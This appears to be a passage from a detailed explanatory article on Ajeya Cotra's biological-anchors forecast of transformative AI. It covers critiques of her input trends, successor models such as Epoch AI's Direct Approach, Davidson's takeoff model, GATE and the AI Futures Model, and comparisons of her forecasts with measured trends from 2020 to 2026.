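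The superforecasters expected spending growth to slow after 2030. Their median forecast was $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030, a doubling every four years. The 8.4-year average doubling time implies about $300 million in 2050, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years after 2030. Hadshar's run applies the 8.4-year average through 2100, so its spending grows faster after 2030 than they forecast.

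Algorithmic progress is the input that the tournament matches least closely. The tournament question covered a single image-classification benchmark and stopped at 2030, but the run uses one rate for all six anchors until 2100. The forecasters also disagreed about whether anyone would keep improving efficiency on that benchmark. One team noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public leaderboard for it, while others extrapolated from the 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019.

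Cotra lengthened the halving times measured on benchmarks before using them, but Hadshar's main run made no such adjustment. As a check, Hadshar applied her estimate of Cotra's adjustment, a factor of 1.7, to the tournament answers. This raised the median halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years, with a range of 2.55 to 5.78 years, but hardly changed the outputs.

The cap explains this result too. Algorithmic progress reaches the cap of 3 OOMs around 2052 with a halving time of 2.72 years, and around 2083 with one of 5.78 years. Both dates come before the median of about 2090, so the total gain from algorithms by then is the same at any of these speeds. The slower rate does reduce the probability of TAI in the 2030s and 2040s. Hadshar's check therefore supports the median but doesn't show that the rate of algorithmic progress is unimportant, and the rate would matter a good deal with a higher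 cap.

The run also does not represent what the superforecasters believed about TAI. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.8% for TAI by 2070, about a ninth of the 35% that the model produces from their inputs. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak, which requires less growth than Cotra's definition. Many of them presumably rejected her compute requirement, or the idea that enough compute would lead to TAI. Their answers were also not very coherent, since in the same survey they gave a 3% chance of such a year by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070.

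### Whether the spending forecasts were plausible

Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the comparison, thought the spending forecasts were too implausible to use. He first thought that even the most aggressive forecasters expected a run of only $140 million in 2032, but the Institute's Josh Rosenberg pointed out that the 95th percentile answer for 2030 was $250 million. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, but even $250 million seemed too low to him, and the median of $100 million was not far above the cost of the most expensive run that had already taken place.

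Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, because they dated from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and any solid information about GPT-4. The response was that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute, and that the success of GPT-3 in 2020 had then shown the value of larger runs. The comparison is loose, because that compute had to cover all of OpenAI's work, not one run. Still, a 95th percentile should cover surprising outcomes, and one run using half of that budget eleven years later would not have been very surprising.

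The timing partly excuses the forecasters, but their forecast still looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeds the XPT median for 2024. Cotra's own trends were also too low. A 2025 review by John Crox, which Astral Codex Ten summarises, found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute.

Kokotajlo also considered the exercise secondary, because he thinks the compute requirement matters far more than the trends. One reader answered that using the XPT numbers would noticeably delay even his forecast, because they include so little growth in spending. Hand arithmetic puts the delay at about five years. His median of 2030 implies a gap of 1.8 OOMs. The cheaper starting run widens the gap to 2.9 OOMs, which would take until about 2035 to close at 0.30 OOM a year.

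Hadshar later published her own preferred inputs, in a personal capacity. She leaned towards Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices, and towards the superforecasters' for algorithmic progress.

| Input | Hadshar's choice | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | About 6 × 10¹⁸ | Epoch AI's measurement, extended at its trend of 0.1 OOM a year |
| Chip price halving time | The most aggressive XPT value, close to Cotra's 2.5 years | The XPT forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked wrong |
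| Largest run in 2025 | $650 million | Halfway between Cotra's conservative figure and her best guess |
| Doubling time of spending | 3 years | Cotra's assumptions looked more like an upper bound than a median |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 1.3 to 2.3 years | Cotra's values, shortened by 35% |

The shorter halving times came from a suggestion by Kokotajlo. He cited a 2022 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, compared with every 13 to 16 months in Cotra's source. He also argued that benchmarks understate progress because they can't measure entirely new abilities. Hadshar expected that effect to be smaller than the opposite bias, which Cotra had corrected for.

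Her inputs give a 53% chance by 2050, against Cotra's 46%. Almost all of the gain comes from the first row, the revised starting price. It buys fifteen times as many FLOP per dollar, which adds 1.2 OOMs and raises the probability by about seven percentage points. Her changes to growth rates have smaller effects, with slower spending growth subtracting about 0.4 OOM and faster algorithmic progress adding at most 0.5 before reaching its cap. She declined to adopt the 53% as her own forecast, partly because she had not formed a view on the compute requirement.

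### How fast chip prices will fall

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett argues that a more realistic halving time for chip prices is 3 to 4 years, not Cotra's 2.5, and that the trend may slow further as chips approach physical limits. He cites an estimate that prices halved every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and a similar slowdown in the growth of the world's fastest supercomputers. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power and so could run faster without overheating.

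Cotra knew about the slowdown and chose 2.5 years as a compromise, because the faster trend before 2008 had lasted much longer and had survived several changes of technology, and because Nvidia's A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor. Barnett finds both reasons weak, especially the second. He gives about a 20% chance that price progress speeds up over the next 20 years and keeps that pace for another 30, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic. He also objects to her use of single numbers for the trends, though this concerns the forecast's width more than its median.

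A slower chip trend seems to have little effect in the date-shift formula, but a much larger one once the ceilings apply. The table shows both results for the 9-OOM gap, with Cotra's other trends unchanged. The last column includes the spending ceiling and the 3-OOM cap on algorithms.

| Chip price halving time | Median without ceilings | Median with ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2050 | 2052 |
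| 3 years | 2051 | 2057 |
| 3.5 years | 2053 | 2062 |
| 4 years | 2054 | 2066 |

By 2050, spending and algorithms have nearly stopped contributing, so closing any remaining gap depends almost entirely on better chips. If chips have improved slowly until then, the gap is larger and takes longer to close.

Karnofsky replied that Barnett had not said what his preferred trend would mean for the overall forecast. Cotra's conservative analysis already used a 3.5-year halving time and limited chip improvement to 4 OOMs. Karnofsky said it still gave about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100, though Cotra's report gives 60%. Barnett answered that this barely supports Karnofsky's earlier statement that every version of the analysis points to TAI this century, since a median of 2100 is at the very end of the century.

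Karnofsky also thought it wrong to slow chip progress and leave everything else in place, because developers would respond to disappointing hardware by putting more effort into software and specialised chips. Barnett replied that researchers need hardware to test new ideas, so slower chip progress might well slow algorithmic progress too. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither changes the median much in Cotra's spreadsheet. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years, the median is about 2062 whether algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.5 years or every 3.5, because algorithmic progress reaches its 3-OOM cap by about 2060 in both cases. The disagreement would matter only if the pace of research also changed that cap.

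Other readers of Barnett's comment questioned whether general chip prices are the right measure. One suggested that specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could make compute for large training runs get cheaper much faster than compute in general for the next few years, and perhaps for ten. Another, who had written the *Transformative AI and Compute* series, noted that most published trends assume a chip's peak speed, which real training runs don't reach. The open-source group EleutherAI had said that connections between chips, rather than the chips themselves, limited the training of its language model GPT-NeoX-20B. Faster connections could therefore raise useful compute per dollar even if chips improved slowly. These replies support Cotra's number for the 2020s better than for later decades, because specialisation yields a one-time gain.

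A more pessimistic commenter, who worked in a related industry, pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and if both trends continued, a single new factory would cost as much as the world's yearly output by about 2080. Factory costs would have to grow about six times more slowly to stay a constant share of the economy. If the fall in chip prices depends on that spending, a price halving time of 3.5 years would become something like twenty years.

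One reply is that newer factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and manufacturers could build smaller factories if money ran short. The commenter doubted that smaller factories would help much, because factories already operate near their most efficient size, and one built for a fiftieth of the cost would produce much less than a fiftieth of the output. The machines that print the finest circuits cost about €150 million each, and their only maker, ASML, sold 42 of them in 2021. Nobody knows how to make a smaller version, since a weaker laser would produce no usable light.

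Stacking transistors in layers is one of the technologies Cotra hoped might extend the trend, but each layer needs its own passes through the machines, and each pass can ruin the chip. If 1% of passes cause a fatal defect, about 90% of chips survive ten passes but only 37% survive a hundred. The argument from Rock's law is strongest for the second half of the century, which is also the period for which Cotra trusted her price forecast least.

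### The forecast with chip progress removed

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist went further than Barnett and argued that the whole forecast depends on chips. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2023 post about a later model, summarises the claim as "Bio Anchors hinges almost entirely on Moore's Law", the long-running trend of chips packing in more transistors. Nostalgebraist limited how far chip prices could fall and checked the resulting chance of TAI by 2100. Cotra's default allows a 144-fold gain from conventional improvements, a further sixfold gain, and a much larger one from technologies not yet developed.

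| Total fall in chip prices | In OOMs | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% |
| About 860-fold (144 × 6) | 2.9 | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold (144 × 600) | 4.9 | 66% |
| About 9 million-fold (144 × 60,000) | 6.9 | 78% |

An essay criticising futurists' predictions misread these results. It took 34% to be the chance after the 144-fold gain, so a further sixfold improvement seemed to add 18 points, almost as much as the next ten-thousandfold improvement. The essay pointed out that this would be absurd behaviour for a model. A forum commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, traced the figure to nostalgebraist's post, where 34% is the chance if computers never improve. The essay's author then corrected the text. Read correctly, the results show the probability rising by six or seven points per OOM throughout, as it should when the requirement is spread over about 20 OOMs.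 A sixfold gain adds about five points.

The commenter also rejected the larger claim, arguing that 7 OOMs is an enormous amount of uncertainty to allow one input, and that physics limits the input from above and ordinary extrapolation limits it from below. The commenter added that the chances of TAI in the next 10 or 20 years would change much less than the chance by 2100, and that the forecast's shape comes mainly from the wide spread of horizon lengths. Alexander's view is milder than either. He sees nothing wrong with a forecast that depends on one important quantity, but thinks the model's many parameters can hide that dependence from readers.

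Nostalgebraist's test concerns the year 2100, but its second row also shows how far the median could move. At Cotra's default rate, chips would become 860 times cheaper than in 2020 by about 2045. If progress stopped there, the chance of TAI would reach only 52% by 2100, which puts the median near the end of the century instead of in 2052. The date-shift formula gives a delay of only about five years if chips stop improving in 2040. That is far too short, because the formula ignores ceilings, and spending and algorithms reach theirs too soon afterwards to make up for the lost chip progress. If chip prices took twenty years to halve, the pessimistic reading of Rock's law, they would fall by 1.2 OOMs between 2020 and 2100, and the chance of TAI by 2100 would be a little over 40%.

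Forecasts with a low enough compute requirement do not depend on chips in this way. Hobbhahn's three medians, which range from 2032 to 2041, all fall before the default price trend would reach the 860-fold mark, so a stall in the mid-2040s would not change them.

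## Interactive tools and models with uncertain inputs

Hobbhahn and Hadshar could re-run the forecast because Cotra had released it as a Python notebook and a template spreadsheet. The notebook builds the compute requirement from inputs such as the brain's FLOP per second, the efficiency multiplier and horizon length. The spreadsheet holds the trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, and turns them into a probability for each year. A user can overwrite any of these numbers, but changing the structure requires rewriting the formulas.

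### Using Cotra's notebook and spreadsheet

Cotra worked with Ought, a research nonprofit, to connect the notebook to Ought's forecasting platform, Elicit. According to *Draft report on AI timelines*, the link let users see other people's forecasts for a parameter before choosing a value. Elicit has since become an assistant for searching research papers, so the link may no longer work. The spreadsheet does not depend on an outside service, and Hadshar was still using a copy in 2023.

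A reader of the announcement argued that even people who reject Cotra's premises can use the model. Someone who thinks that data, not computation, holds AI back can greatly increase the compute requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a forecast of how fast data gathering will improve. This works for any obstacle that shrinks at a steady rate, but less well for a missing idea that might arrive suddenly or never.

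Testing one input at a time in the spreadsheet takes a few minutes. The user makes a fresh copy and notes the default results, a median of about 2052 and an 18% chance by 2036. The user then overwrites one cell, such as the cost of the largest training run in 2025, and notes both results again before restoring the cell and trying a value on the other side of the default. The table gives hand estimates of the expected results, using the 9-OOM gap, the spending ceiling and a cap of 3 OOMs on algorithmic progress.

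| Largest run in 2025 | Chance by 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About 13% | 2054 |
| $1 billion (default) | 18% | 2052 |
| $10 billion | About 23% | 2052 |

The larger run raises the chance by 2036 but does not change the median, because both spending paths reach the ceiling before the median date. A user who recorded only the median would conclude that a larger starting run makes no difference, so it helps to also record the chance by at least one early date.

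### Growth rates entered as single numbers

Cotra expected many readers to know more than she did about the three trends, and encouraged them to enter their own estimates. But the model accepts only a single number for each trend, so the final distribution leaves out a user's uncertainty about it. This was Barnett's main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He thought it was a mistake to read the published curve as covering all the uncertainty about the date. He expected that accounting for uncertainty in the trends would shift the curve later and make it much wider. It would then hardly narrow his pre-2020 belief that transformative AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

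Kokotajlo replied that extra uncertainty thickens both tails, so Barnett's point should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. He wished someone would extend the spreadsheet to include uncertainty about chip prices and algorithms.

A small calculation can test both claims. It ignores the ceilings and assumes that the compute requirement follows a bell curve centred 9 OOMs above what the largest project of 2025 could buy, with a standard deviation of 5 OOMs. With growth fixed at 0.36 OOM a year, the chance of meeting the requirement is 16% by 2036 and 50% by 2050, close to the published 18% and 46%. The other two columns replace the fixed rate with three equally likely rates.

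| | Growth fixed at 0.36 OOM a year | Growth of 0.18, 0.36 or 0.54 | Growth of 0.18, 0.36 or 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Chance by 2040 | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Chance of a date after 2070 | 7% | 22% | 22% |

Both tails thicken, as Kokotajlo said, but the late tail thickens far more. An error of 0.18 OOM a year adds up to 0.9 OOM by 2030, which is small compared with the 5-OOM spread of the requirement. By 2070 it adds up to 8 OOMs. The model's ceilings would thicken the late tail further, because they slow growth most in the second half of the century.

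The median depends on how the user expresses uncertainty. In the middle column, the rate is as likely to be 0.18 too high as too low, and the median stays at 2050. In the last column, growth is as likely to be twice as fast as half as fast, and the median moves earlier, to about 2047. Barnett's later date therefore comes from his separate argument that chip prices will fall more slowly, not from uncertainty alone.

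One forecaster, commenting on the red-teaming critique of Karnofsky, reported re-running a version of Cotra's model with formal confidence intervals on its variables but had not published the results. The models that followed Cotra's also changed the structure.

### The Direct Approach: scaling laws in place of anchors

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in 2023, keeps Cotra's three trends and her ceiling on spending but replaces the six anchors with a scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to existing language models, that predicts how badly a model will guess the next word fragment, or token, from its size and training data:

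L = E + A × N^−0.34 + B × D^−0.28

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are fitted constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The error above E measures how much the model's text differs from human text. A judge who reads enough of the text will notice the difference, but has to read more when the model is better. Under the Direct Approach, a model counts as transformative once an expert judge would need to read about as much as a whole scientific paper, or several, to tell its work from a human's.

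Two inputs turn that idea into a number. The first is how many tokens the judge must need, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 (an average paper has about 5,600). The second is a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Its median is 53, and 70% of its distribution lies between about 10 and 290. Both distributions came from internal polls at Epoch AI, which calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters.

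The result is very sensitive to both. For a perfect judge, the text needed is inversely proportional to the error above E, so requiring ten times as much text means cutting that error tenfold. This takes about 10^2.9 times as many parameters and 10^3.6 times as much data. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises by 6.5 OOMs. Epoch AI thinks the method gives an upper bound, so it shrinks every requirement by a factor of 5/7 on the log scale, measured from 10²⁵ FLOP, which reduces the increase to about 4.7 OOMs. By this calculation, the middle 70% of the slowdown factor alone spans nearly 7 OOMs of training computation, as much as the distance between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

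The model also uses distributions for the trends. Each simulation starts from fixed values, such as $60 million for the largest training run, then draws growth rates for spending, algorithms and chip specialisation, a limit on algorithmic progress, and a ceiling on spending as a share of world output. For each year, it multiplies the three trends together and checks whether the result exceeds the requirement drawn for that simulation. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which the result has exceeded the requirement by then.

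Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, also put the XPT forecasts into this model, replacing only the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress.

| | Epoch AI's 2023 defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, OOMs a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
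| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending accounted for most of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress led to earlier dates in Cotra's model, because it was faster than hers, but leads to later dates in this one, because Epoch AI used more recent measurements that show faster progress. The same forecast can therefore move a median in either direction, depending on the default it replaces. The ranking covers only inputs the tournament asked about. Hadshar did not change the judge's slowdown or the length of text, which probably matter at least as much. Each figure is an average of five runs, because results vary slightly between runs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 53% by 2070, while they gave under 4% when asked directly. This gap is even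 larger than with Cotra's model.

Epoch AI changed its own defaults soon afterwards, in October 2023. It based spending growth on all significant training runs instead of only the largest, which raised the range to 146–246% a year. The published median is now 2029, with a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 91% by 2100. Most of the seven-year shift probably comes from the change in spending growth. The middle value for the spending ceiling is about 0.14% of world output, or about $165 billion. Starting from $61 million in 2023, spending would reach that ceiling in about 2039 at the old rate and about 2030 at the new one.

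Epoch AI switched off the model's interactive browser version in March 2024 but still offers the code. Anyone rebuilding the model from its description should use the spending and algorithm inputs in the main text, because the appendix lists older ones.

### Davidson's takeoff model: AI that speeds up its own development

The Direct Approach treats the trends as uncertain but still extrapolates them from the past. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy derives them from research spending and the work AI itself does. It mainly studies takeoff speed, measured as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AI that could automate all of them. It also estimates arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

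Davidson keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but raises it by one OOM because AGI is a higher bar than TAI. He also cuts the chance that every anchor is too low from 10% to 4%. For each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can now do. This automation speeds up chip research, algorithm research and economic growth, which makes the next training run larger. Automating 20% of research tasks multiplies research output by 1.2 to 2, and automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8. Davidson also assumes that investment jumps once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because investors then recognize its value.

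Much of this depends on one new input, the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If the compute needed for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier, because useful AI comes sooner and has longer to help develop it.

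| Compute requirement for AGI | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement by 6 OOMs delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. Each additional OOM adds less delay when AI helps to build its successors. Part of the difference comes from the gap, which Davidson widens in the harder cases.

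Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, with inputs drawn between Davidson's conservative and aggressive values, to get a distribution of dates. Because the investment trends are not independent, Davidson linked the draws so that a run with fast growth in one kind of AI investment tends to have fast growth in the others. The median date is 2043, ten years before Cotra's, and the 10% point is late 2029, a little over a year before hers. The 90% point is still after 2100.

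The report also estimates how far some separate changes move the date of AGI.

| Change | Effect on the date of AGI |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research and economic growth before AGI | About 6 years earlier |
| The largest run's share of world GDP grows faster | About 2 years earlier |
| Algorithms improve faster than one doubling every 2.5 years | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| A smaller model can make up for its size by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier |
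| The median requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP | About 10 years earlier |

The published parameter-importance analysis moves each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the rest fixed, and ranks the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The compute requirement for AGI has the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap, then the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the return on software research. This ranking doesn't carry over to arrival dates, because a narrow FLOP gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later. A setting that counts as aggressive in the analysis can therefore be conservative for the arrival date.

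Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website that accompanies the report. The website has a playground for entering inputs, the results of the simulations, a mathematical description of the model and a link to the code. Epoch AI calls the parameter-importance analysis "superficial" and recommends the simulations as the better summary.

A critic who read that code found an assumption that no setting on the website controls. The user enters the requirement for AGI and the gap, and the program calculates the requirement for every lower level of automation by stretching one fixed curve. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, but that automating 20% of tasks still takes 10³². The gap then has to rise from 4 to 7 OOMs, which stretches the whole curve and lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks from about 10^30.6 to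 10^29.5 FLOP. In the model, investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, although the user only meant to make the last tasks harder. When the critic rewrote the curve to keep the requirements for early tasks unchanged, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

The critic credited Davidson with an argument for the original curve, that if tasks beyond the 20% mark are spread out in difficulty, the ones before it probably are too. But a reader who disagrees has to edit the code to change the curve. The critic also doubted the headline finding that slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because it holds only when the gap alone changes. Whatever makes takeoff slow in reality might also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers. Changing both inputs together and removing the option of thinking longer produced a slower takeoff and later AGI.

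### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Users of Cotra's model enter a path for spending, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates one. *GATE* keeps effective compute and the idea that enough of it will automate every task, which it credits to Cotra among others. It adds a model of the whole economy, in which a hypothetical planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. Users can change the compute needed for full automation, the returns on research, the limits of chip efficiency, the cost of expanding production quickly, and how well AI labour can replace human labour. The model then projects investment, automation and growth over time.

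By default the planner knows exactly how much computation automation will take, and so invests at once. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, the default settings immediately assign 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run in 2025 is about $240 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much the model depends on its investment rule. Epoch AI considers the resulting growth forecast of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely. It offers three optional additions that restrain the model: investors who are unsure whether automation will work, developers who cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who are slow to change jobs. It advises readers to treat the results as qualitative, not as precise predictions. The first addition represents investors'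 own uncertainty, so it changes how much they spend but does not by itself put a range around the forecast date.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, moved further from Cotra's method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) keeps effective compute and AI that speeds up research, but extrapolates METR's task-length measurements for coding instead of comparing AI with the brain. The user guesses what task length would mark an Automated Coder, an AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff, and the trend gives the effective compute needed to reach it. The model also adds the compute researchers need for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Running it many times with different settings gives a distribution of results, and anyone can enter their own values on its website.

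The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the METR trend. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last, and with his settings the model forecasts the Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, moves the forecast to 2034. If task length instead doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, the exponential trend gives 2030.

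Between April and December 2025, changes in modelling moved this group's forecasts more than new data did. The new model's median date for a similar milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human coders, is about five years later than the previous model's. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development, partly because the earlier model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. One year comes from including the computation for experiments, one from slower growth in computation and staff, and one from revised parameter values.

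AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year the group gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

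In this simple version, which can be calculated by hand, raising the target from 20 to 32 adds only three or four months to the forecast. Lowering current uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, adds almost two years, because the excess then starts at 0.04. The starting measurement therefore matters far more than the threshold. The reverse is true in Cotra's model, where the threshold is far more uncertain than the starting point.

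The table compares the five tools. Their medians are not directly comparable because they refer to different events. An Automated Coder should arrive well before TAI, and Davidson's definition of AGI is more demanding than TAI. The last column is based on published tests where they exist and otherwise on the hand estimates above. For GATE, it is a judgment based on how the default settings behave.

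| Tool | What it keeps from biological anchors | What it replaces or adds | Event and median date | Input with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's notebook and spreadsheet (2020) | Everything | Nothing | TAI is affordable, about 2052 | Horizon length, at the default growth rates |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Three trends and a spending ceiling | A scaling law for the anchors, distributions for the trends | TAI, 2036 at first and later 2029 | Spending growth among the trends, the judge's slowdown and the length of text in the requirement |
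| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The compute requirement | Research spending and automation drive the trends | AI able to do all cognitive tasks, 2043 | The compute requirement |
| GATE (2025) | A compute threshold for full automation | A planner chooses investment | AGI, 2034 with median settings | Probably the rule for investing |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Effective compute | Coding benchmarks for the anchors, automated research | Automated Coder, 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings | The shape of the benchmark trend |

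## What measured trends from 2020 to 2026 show about the inputs

Cotra's model and most of its successors need forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and six years of data now exist to compare with her forecasts. The data show which trend she misjudged most and roughly how many years that error added to her median, but they can't settle how much computation TAI will take.

### Spending and chip prices

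In February 2026, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with measurements that John Crox had collected for a 2025 update of Davidson's model. He concluded that both forecasts were close on spending and chip prices but too low on algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year compared with a forecast of about 1.3-fold.

Cotra's default assumptions about spending and chip prices, taken together, closely predicted the size of the largest training run in 2025. They had that year's largest project paying $1 billion for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $490 million. That is half the spending Cotra expected, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation. The two errors nearly cancel, and the remaining 0.1 OOM moves the median by about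 three months. Grok 4's roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is also closer to Cotra's 2020 estimate than to her 2022 estimate, which was almost ten times higher.

Companies may have spent more than the public figures show. Cotra allowed for unreleased runs costing two to eight times as much as the largest public one, which would mean $1 billion to $4 billion in 2025. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts public cost estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run it shows still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, though the data cover only some models.

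Cotra's growth rates fit the measured trends less well than her 2025 values do. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026. An older Epoch AI analysis of data from 2016 onwards found growth of 2.4-fold a year and projected the first billion-dollar training run by 2027, two years later than Cotra did. Both rates are far above the 1.3-fold a year that her defaults assume from 2025 onwards, after a fast rise to $1 billion.

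Chip performance per dollar has also grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years in her model and the 3 to 4 years that Barnett thought more realistic. The period is short and the growth was uneven, since performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then doubled within about a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the rate is about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year. Both figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach.

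Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra and Davidson left out. Runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The omission matters little for Cotra because her spending input is the cost of a run, and a longer run on the same chips costs more.

### Why the forecast for algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra's main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's OpenAI study of image classifiers, which found the 16-month halving time. They retrained only six models, each until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. Outside machine learning, they found that the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Paul Christiano told Cotra that Katja Grace's older survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

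Cotra then slowed these rates to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, partly because a transformative model may need progress on several somewhat separate problems at once, such as vision, language and movement.

Cotra's middle value for algorithmic progress is a gain of 1.3-fold a year. The study she started from found a 16-month halving time, or 1.7-fold a year, and later work on language models found threefold. On a log scale, her downward adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The other 70% comes from the difference between the study and the later work.

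Alexander attributes that difference to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the simple savings, while there was more left to gain on the hardest tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate of a nine-month halving time, or a 2.5-fold gain a year, also came from image classification. Cotra did not have that paper, and a comment at Astral Codex Ten defends her by saying that the study she used was the only one of its kind at the time.

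Her critics also got the rate wrong. Hobbhahn's most aggressive inputs, chosen two years later with more data, imply a gain of at most twofold a year, and the XPT superforecasters' median implies about 1.5-fold.

### What correcting each trend does to the median

The table gives hand estimates that replace Cotra's trends with measured ones, first separately and then together. All of them start from the 9-OOM gap in 2025 and keep the spending ceiling of 1% of GDP. The third column also keeps the medium-horizon anchor's cap of 3 OOMs on algorithmic progress, and the last column removes that cap.

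| Trend replaced | Yearly growth, forecast and measured | Median with the cap | Median without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2052 | 2051 |
| Spending | 1.3× and 3.5× | 2052 | 2051 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× and 1.5× | 2047 | 2047 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× and 3× | 2052 | 2037 |
| All three | 2.3× and about 16× | 2044 | 2035 |

Spending has the largest error in its growth rate after 2025, but this error doesn't change the median because spending gets close to its ceiling before 2050 even on the slow path. The chip error is the smallest of the three, but it moves the median five years because chips can keep improving through the 2040s.

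Changing the rate of algorithmic progress moves the median by 14 years, but only without the cap on total progress. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Cotra therefore got both the rate and the cap wrong, and either error was enough to keep the date near 2050.

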